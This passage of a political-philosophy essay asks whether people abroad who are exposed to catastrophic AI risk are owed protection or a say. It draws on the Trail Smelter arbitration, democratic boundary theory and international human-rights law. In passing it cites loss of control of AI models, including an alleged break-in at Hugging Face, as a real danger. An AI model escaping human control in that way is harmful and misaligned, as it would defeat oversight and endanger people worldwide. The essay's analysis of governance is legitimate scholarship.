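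More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, but that is only about one person in 80,000. The signatories don't need anyone's authority to ask a company not to endanger them, but the ban they want would also delay any cures that superintelligence might bring to people who want them. They can reasonably answer that the public could end the ban by agreeing to end it, whereas the companies' missions don't require public agreement.

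The signatories didn't specify which public has to agree or how to measure its agreement. The institute released a poll alongside the statement in which 64% of American adults said superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe or never be built. If strong buy-in means the agreement of Americans, the woman in Nairobi is no better off under the condition than under the companies' promises. Requiring the agreement of people everywhere would mean finding a way to ask them.

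### A coalition of democracies

Amodei would give elected governments a larger role. In an essay of June 2026, he proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments could then block a model that failed, much as they can ground an unsafe aircraft. A coalition of democracies would coordinate its rules, share advanced chips among trusted partners and keep them from adversaries. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes the proposal and criticises its international half.

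There is a case for such a coalition. Voters can remove a government that takes reckless risks with AI, but not a company or a dictator that does the same. A few governments with similar laws can also agree on rules faster than the whole world can. And if an authoritarian state built the most powerful systems first, people abroad would probably have even less influence over how it used them.

Ryan objects that the dangers Amodei describes would also reach countries outside the coalition. An engineered virus would infect people under any kind of government, and countries with weak hospitals and poor cyber defences would be among the most exposed. Yet developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only once, as recipients of benefits that the coalition might choose to distribute.

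Even a coalition of every democracy would leave out most people. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, estimated in 2025 that 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies, including India. If India counted as a democracy and joined, the coalition would still contain only about 46% of humanity. People in the remaining countries would have no say in the coalition's rules and often little say in their own government's. Excluding them because their governments are undemocratic would give them even less protection against decisions made elsewhere.

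Kenya holds competitive elections, so it might qualify. But the existing members would decide whether to admit it, and Kenyans would have no vote on that.

Ryan also doubts that the coalition would work. Inspectors need access to the dangerous systems, and some of those will be in countries the coalition treats as adversaries. Ryan prefers the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models, because they were built for rivals as well as friends. Inspection is hard even when rivals are included, and Ryan acknowledges that talks on biological weapons inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The nuclear treaty is also an awkward model for outsiders, because it lets five states keep weapons that it forbids to its other members.

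Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on how to verify compliance with AI rules, and wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central part in setting testing standards. A body with broader legitimacy than any one coalition would then certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. If Kenya had a seat on that body, its government would make a representative claim on the woman's behalf. She might not like what it said, but she could help vote it out of office.

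## The Trail Smelter case and the view that outsiders are owed protection, not a vote

A seat on a world body would give Kenya's government a part in decisions about dangerous AI. But perhaps the company and its government owe the woman in Nairobi only safety, not a part in those decisions. People often have a just complaint about a decision without having any right to help make it. The standard example in international law is the Trail Smelter case, a dispute about smoke.

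### Smoke over Stevens County

Trail is a town in British Columbia, about seven miles north of the US border. Its lead and zinc smelter was one of the largest on the continent. According to the awards in Trans-Lex's *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952), the smelter's owner built two 409-foot chimneys in the 1920s and greatly increased production. By 1930 the smelter was releasing about 10,000 tons of sulphur a month. Winds carried sulphur dioxide down the Columbia valley into Stevens County, Washington, where it damaged crops and trees.

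J. H. Stroh, a farmer, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that it was doing damage, and paid a number of farmers. In 1928 local people formed a Citizens' Protective Association, whose members could not settle without its board's consent, and the private settlements stopped. By then the US government had taken up the matter. A joint commission of the two countries assessed the damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. In its report, which the United Nations reprinted, the commission refused to compensate business owners for lost trade.

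The fumes continued, so in 1935 the two governments signed a treaty. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000, and a tribunal of an American, a Canadian and a Belgian would decide the rest. In 1938 the tribunal awarded another $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. It considered its data too poor to settle the smelter's future, so it put the plant under temporary rules for more than two years while experts collected better data.

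The final award, in March 1941, held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. Canada was therefore responsible for the conduct of a private company. The tribunal also set hourly limits on the smelter's sulphur emissions, which varied with the wind, the turbulence of the air, the season and the time of day. For example, if a recorder between Trail and the border showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for 40 minutes during the growing season, and the wind direction was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions until the air cleared.

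The farmers had no vote in Canada, and a vote would hardly have helped them. In 1930, about 1,100 people lived around Northport, the nearest American town, and nearly 700,000 lived in British Columbia. The people around Northport would have made up about one person in 620 in a joint electorate.

They had also lived near a polluter in a place where they did have the vote. An American smelter operated on and off in Northport until 1921, and for some years it released about 70 tons of sulphur a day. The tribunal's account of how the smelter's neighbours protected themselves mentions lawsuits in the county courts and "smoke easements" (rights to pollute that the company bought from some 50 landowners), but not elections.

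Someone who takes this lesson from Trail can agree with almost everything the woman in Nairobi says, including that the company endangers her, that it has no right to do so, and that some authority should stop it. But on this view, none of this puts her in the demos that decides on American AI policy, just as sulphur did not put Stroh in the Canadian one. At least four arguments support this view, and because they start from different premises, a good reply to one may not answer the others.

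### Just treatment and taking part

Miller argues, in Bowman's collection, that a vote might get a better result for someone whose interests are at stake, but only if her side then wins. If she is still in the minority, the majority can vote as before, or even harden its position against her.

Miller also doubts another possible defense of the all-affected principle, that people should take part in decisions that affect them even if they lose. He quotes the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra, who distinguishes a claim to just treatment by another group from a claim to join in its decisions. Miller thinks a person can usually demand only that the decision-makers give her interests due consideration. Sometimes they should also consult her, and more rarely they should include her in making the decision.

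This argument is stronger for AI than for most topics. Kenyans are about 0.7% of humanity, so in a worldwide vote on whether to accept a dangerous training run, everyone else could outvote them, perhaps hoping for new medicines. A legal right not to face more than a certain risk would protect the woman in Nairobi even if she lost every vote, so it may be worth more to a small minority than a ballot.

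But Miller makes an exception for people whose lives a government shapes with its laws, so his argument leaves her out only if exposure to the risk isn't subjection. Miller would probably say it isn't, since most Kenyans' lives go on as before unless the run goes wrong. A republican would answer that the slave of a kind master may also live much as he likes.

### What a demos needs in order to work

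Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that territorial states should set the limits of the demos because they meet the conditions for democracy better than any alternative. One condition is political equality, which includes both equal formal rights and a real chance to influence decisions. People have that chance only if differences in money, information and motivation are not too great. The other condition is solidarity, which means that citizens care enough about one another to listen, accept defeat and pay for programmes that help the poor.

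An electorate of everyone whom a decision affects or coerces could be enormous, and people in a huge electorate have less reason to take part. Song cites studies that found the highest turnout in very small countries such as Malta. Such an electorate would also be unstable, because each decision would need a different set of voters. Representatives wouldn't know whom they answered to, and people would spend most of their time arguing about who may vote.

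The instability would hardly matter for worldwide catastrophes, which always expose everyone, but the size would matter a great deal. Song discusses a statistical study that found larger countries do slightly better on a standard index of democracy, but replies that the same index rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, when no Swiss woman could vote. Song thinks a world state would be no better, because it might become a tyranny or impose one culture on everyone, and each person's voice in it would be tiny.

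These practical arguments show only that giving the woman in Nairobi a vote in a global electorate would damage democracy, not that she has no claim to a say. Song also offers outsiders more than protection. States could limit themselves by treaty, and two countries could give each other seats in their parliaments, with a right to speak and perhaps to vote on some matters. Miller has proposed that foreign representatives be allowed to speak but not vote, and others have proposed forums of randomly chosen citizens from several countries. Under Miller's scheme, a Kenyan representative could address Congress before it voted on rules for training runs. Song admits that powerful states might treat such representatives as tokens.

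### Who decides, how, and what

Valentini thinks philosophers have confused three questions: who should make a decision, how they should make it, and what they should decide. Candidates for a university job, like Harvard's rejected applicants, can demand fair treatment but not a say in the decision. In many such cases, people's interests affect how others should decide but not who should decide.

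Valentini similarly argues that being subject to someone's power doesn't always entitle a person to a say in it, which is a greater threat to the woman's case. A teacher claims authority over her pupils, yet they don't get a vote on the exam. The police may drag an intruder out of a flat even though he had no part in the owner's decision to keep him out. Valentini sees democracy as one way of allocating decisions, justified where it serves values such as equality, stability and respect for rights. If so, the company might rule the woman in Nairobi and still not owe her a say.

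Valentini's test case is from 2016, when Valentini, an Italian living in Britain, could vote in neither the Brexit referendum nor the American presidential election. The American result seemed more important and harder to escape, but exclusion from the referendum felt more unjust. Valentini's first reason is that Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas a worldwide vote for the American president would be unworkable. The second is that Britain was changing the terms on which those residents had moved there.

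By this reasoning, the United States does not wrong the woman in Nairobi by leaving her out of its elections. But it would be feasible to hold an independent hearing on each of a few dozen training runs, so the feasibility objection counts against giving her a vote, not against giving her any say at all. The pupils and the job candidates are also different, because their taking part would defeat the purpose of the activity. An exam that pupils set for themselves, for example, tests nothing. A hearing for people at risk might delay a training run or expose some of the company's secrets, but the company could still build a useful AI system.

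### Illegitimate but not wrong

The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff disputes a different step. Abizadeh argued that a border regime is democratically illegitimate if foreigners have no part in making it. Steinhoff replies that even if this is true, it doesn't show that the regime is morally wrong or violates anybody's rights. If a king freed every slave in his country by decree, the decree would be democratically illegitimate because nobody voted for it, but it would be strange to call it wrong for that reason.

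Steinhoff is right that the label proves nothing by itself. His objection works best against people who derive a right to a say from the meaning of the word "democracy", as Andrić does in his later defence of the all-subjected principle. It works less well against Abizadeh, who starts from personal autonomy, or Pettit, who starts from domination, because the woman in Nairobi could make either moral complaint without mentioning democracy. Steinhoff considers replies by Abizadeh and Maxime Lepoutre and thinks they fail. But to defeat her complaint he would have to show that nothing is wrong with being at another's mercy, and the example of the king doesn't show that.

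### A duty to regulate AI

Anyone who defends protection should say what that protection would consist of. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) combine two legal ideas to argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

One is the *precautionary principle*. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, states agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle comes from environmental law and has spread to public health. Druzin and colleagues think it now extends to any threat to humanity's existence. They quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who told climate negotiators in 1991 that small islands could not wait for proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

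Lawyers disagree about the precautionary principle's status, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law. On a weaker reading, the principle permits states to regulate uncertain dangers but doesn't require them to.

The other idea, the right to life, has a firmer basis. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects it, and the Human Rights Committee monitors compliance with the covenant. The right binds states and not companies, so the company in California owes the woman nothing under it. But a state must also protect life from private firms, and even from natural disasters. The committee says this duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats, including those that never kill anyone, so it can apply to a pure risk. Druzin and colleagues also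 cite a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state can be responsible for serious damage abroad if the cause lies on its territory.

European judges have held that such a duty requires a state to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. In a case about industrial pollution, the European Court of Human Rights found against Romania because the state had failed to assess the risks properly and to inform the public. For an AI training run, the duty would require an official assessment, a licence, continuing supervision and the prosecution of developers who ignored a grave danger. The duty resembles that of due diligence in the 2025 climate opinion.

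Critics of precaution most often object that it gives up the certain benefits of AI to avoid speculative harms. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and leading critic of the precautionary principle, favours a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate.

Their case is weaker on precedent, because most of their examples concern pollution, waste dumps or reservoirs, where officials knew what the danger was. They also cite a complaint to the Human Rights Committee by Torres Strait islanders, who said rising seas could make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. In 2022 the committee found that Australia had breached some of the islanders' rights, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to act. The decision gives less support than it seems to, because a government could also argue that there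 is still time to act on AI for as long as nobody knows when a catastrophe might come.

The woman in Nairobi would also struggle to use the right, because the United States has ratified the covenant but not the protocol that lets individuals complain to the committee. Under present law, she may have a right against the US government but no international body that can hear her complaint.

### Accountability or superintelligence

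AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the attention that superintelligence receives. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable stop asking which systems society wants and who should build them.

AlgorithmWatch also objects to false precision. Surveys of experts about the future of AI collect opinions, not frequencies like those of coin tosses. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by countless future generations, the product outweighs every present injustice. AlgorithmWatch thinks this suits the companies, because either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or it doesn't and nobody cares about profits any more. It prefers to assess how AI systems affect people's rights,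 and to investigate data centres, discrimination and the conditions of the workers who train AI.

The warning about precision applies to any figure like one in 1,000. But the woman in Nairobi objects to a risk to her own life, so her complaint doesn't depend on future generations. Loss of control also looks less speculative than it did when Loi and colleagues wrote in September 2025. The break-in at Hugging Face came ten months later, and an organisation that investigates concrete harm could investigate it.

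The two proposals overlap in practice, because an inspector with the power to enter an AI company could check both how it treats its workers and how it contains its models. But AlgorithmWatch also wants "inclusive governance processes" and a shift of power towards the communities that AI affects. It treats these as part of accountability, so it does not support the view that outsiders need only protection.

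### Nobody left to compensate

Compensation was half of the remedy in the Trail case, but it can't help people who have died, and it would not work well for survivors either. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, or 830 million people, a company worth $500 billion, as OpenAI was when it restructured, could pay about $600 for each death by selling everything it owned. The threat of a lawsuit can't deter a company from causing harm thousands of times larger than it could pay for.

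The objector can reasonably answer that the emission limits mattered more than the compensation, and that limits work before harm occurs. But the tribunal's method of setting limits doesn't carry over to AI. It had years of readings from recorders on both sides of the border, and it tested temporary rules on a working smelter before setting permanent ones. If the temporary rules had been too lax, some alfalfa would have died, and the tribunal could have tightened the limits. An AI catastrophe is irreversible, so nobody can set limits on AI by waiting to see whether they are too lax.

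The objector therefore has to give up the requirement of clear and convincing evidence of injury. A better rule would let an independent court stop a training run until the developer showed that the run was safe enough. Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice, supported reversing the burden of proof in this way in 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case about French nuclear tests. He reasoned that whoever creates a danger often holds most of the information about it, as AI companies do. The court declined to reverse the burden in a later case about pulp mills, so this rule is a proposal for what the law should be.

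### Safe enough for whom?

A court that asks whether a run is safe enough needs a limit on the acceptable risk. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in a million would cut the expected deaths from 830,000 to 830. A strict limit might delay a cure for malaria, but the people waiting for that cure could also die in a catastrophe that a lax limit allowed. As with Aaronson's 2%, an expert's estimate of the risk doesn't settle how much of it other people should bear.

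The objector can point out that courts and regulators routinely make such judgements. The Trail tribunal had two scientists to advise it, and its treaty directed it to seek a solution "just to all parties concerned", which included the smelter. The public did not vote on the sulphur dioxide emissions. Miller adds that rules can be legitimate without being democratic, and that states can create valuable international rules by negotiation.

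But regulators normally work within laws that an elected parliament has passed and can change. If American regulators set the limit for training runs, the woman in Nairobi has no vote for the legislature that makes those laws. If states negotiate the limit, as Miller suggests, Kenya's government takes part, and she has an indirect say because she can vote that government out. The objector can accept this without giving her a place in the American demos, but can no longer claim that she is owed only protection.

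### Protection that someone can withdraw

*Trail Smelter Arbitration*, an encyclopedia article, makes the farmers' protection sound more secure than it was. It calls the case the first to recognise a country's liability for damage to another even when no treaty required it to prevent that damage. But the tribunal existed only because Canada had agreed to it, and it noted that Canada had accepted responsibility in the 1935 treaty. For damage after the period the tribunal covered, the treaty provided only that the governments "may" arrange compensation.

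The farmers also did not control the money. Canada paid it to the US government, and the tribunal stated that it was not ruling on individuals' claims. In 1950 the United States returned $8,828.19 of unused compensation, according to EBSCO's *Arbitration Affirms National Responsibility for Pollution*.

A republican will say that this kind of protection makes outsiders safer but still leaves them dependent on the goodwill of the powerful. If Congress gave foreigners a right to safety from AI, it could repeal that right the following year, and the woman in Nairobi couldn't vote against the repeal.

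The objector's best answer is to make the right to protection hard to take away. A treaty could guarantee it, and an independent international court could enforce it. The objector can add that governments have often taken away people's votes too. A right that judges reliably enforce may be more secure than a vote in a country with a weak constitution.

This is true, but it changes what the objector is offering. If the United States could not weaken the treaty without Kenya's agreement, Kenya would have a veto over any change to its people's protection, and so a share of the power to decide. If the United States could leave the treaty at a year's notice, the protection would again depend on American goodwill. The objector can make the protection more secure only by giving outsiders, or somebody who answers to them, more control over it.

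### Is a right to contest already a say?

Whether the power to contest gives outsiders only protection or also a say depends on what they can contest. Suppose American law limits the risk of any training run to one in a million, and a Kenyan can go to court if a company exceeds the limit. She is protected by a rule that other people wrote. Now suppose she can also argue that the limit is too lax, before judges who are independent of the company and the US government and who can order a stricter one. She then has a say, though not a vote, because she can help to change the rule. Contestation, as republicans understand it, includes this second power.

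A person has a say if there is a reliable way for her objections to change the result. A court that must hear an outsider's objections and can act on them provides one, though it doesn't give her an equal share in the final decision. Someone could reply that the outsider only supplies arguments, because judges decide such a case on its merits. But a person can have a say without deciding the result alone, as voters do.

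The farmers in the Trail case had considerable say in how the dispute was settled, so the case is a poor example of protection without a say. They had no vote in Canada, but they could vote for the U.S. government, which negotiated the treaty on equal terms with Canada's government and chose one of the three arbitrators. The United States also complained that the fumes had violated its sovereignty, meaning its right to decide what happens on American soil. The tribunal did not rule on that complaint because the questions set out in the treaty covered only damage.

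The woman in Nairobi can also vote for a government that could speak for her. But the United States has signed no treaty with Kenya about AI training runs, and there is no tribunal to which Kenya could appoint an arbitrator.
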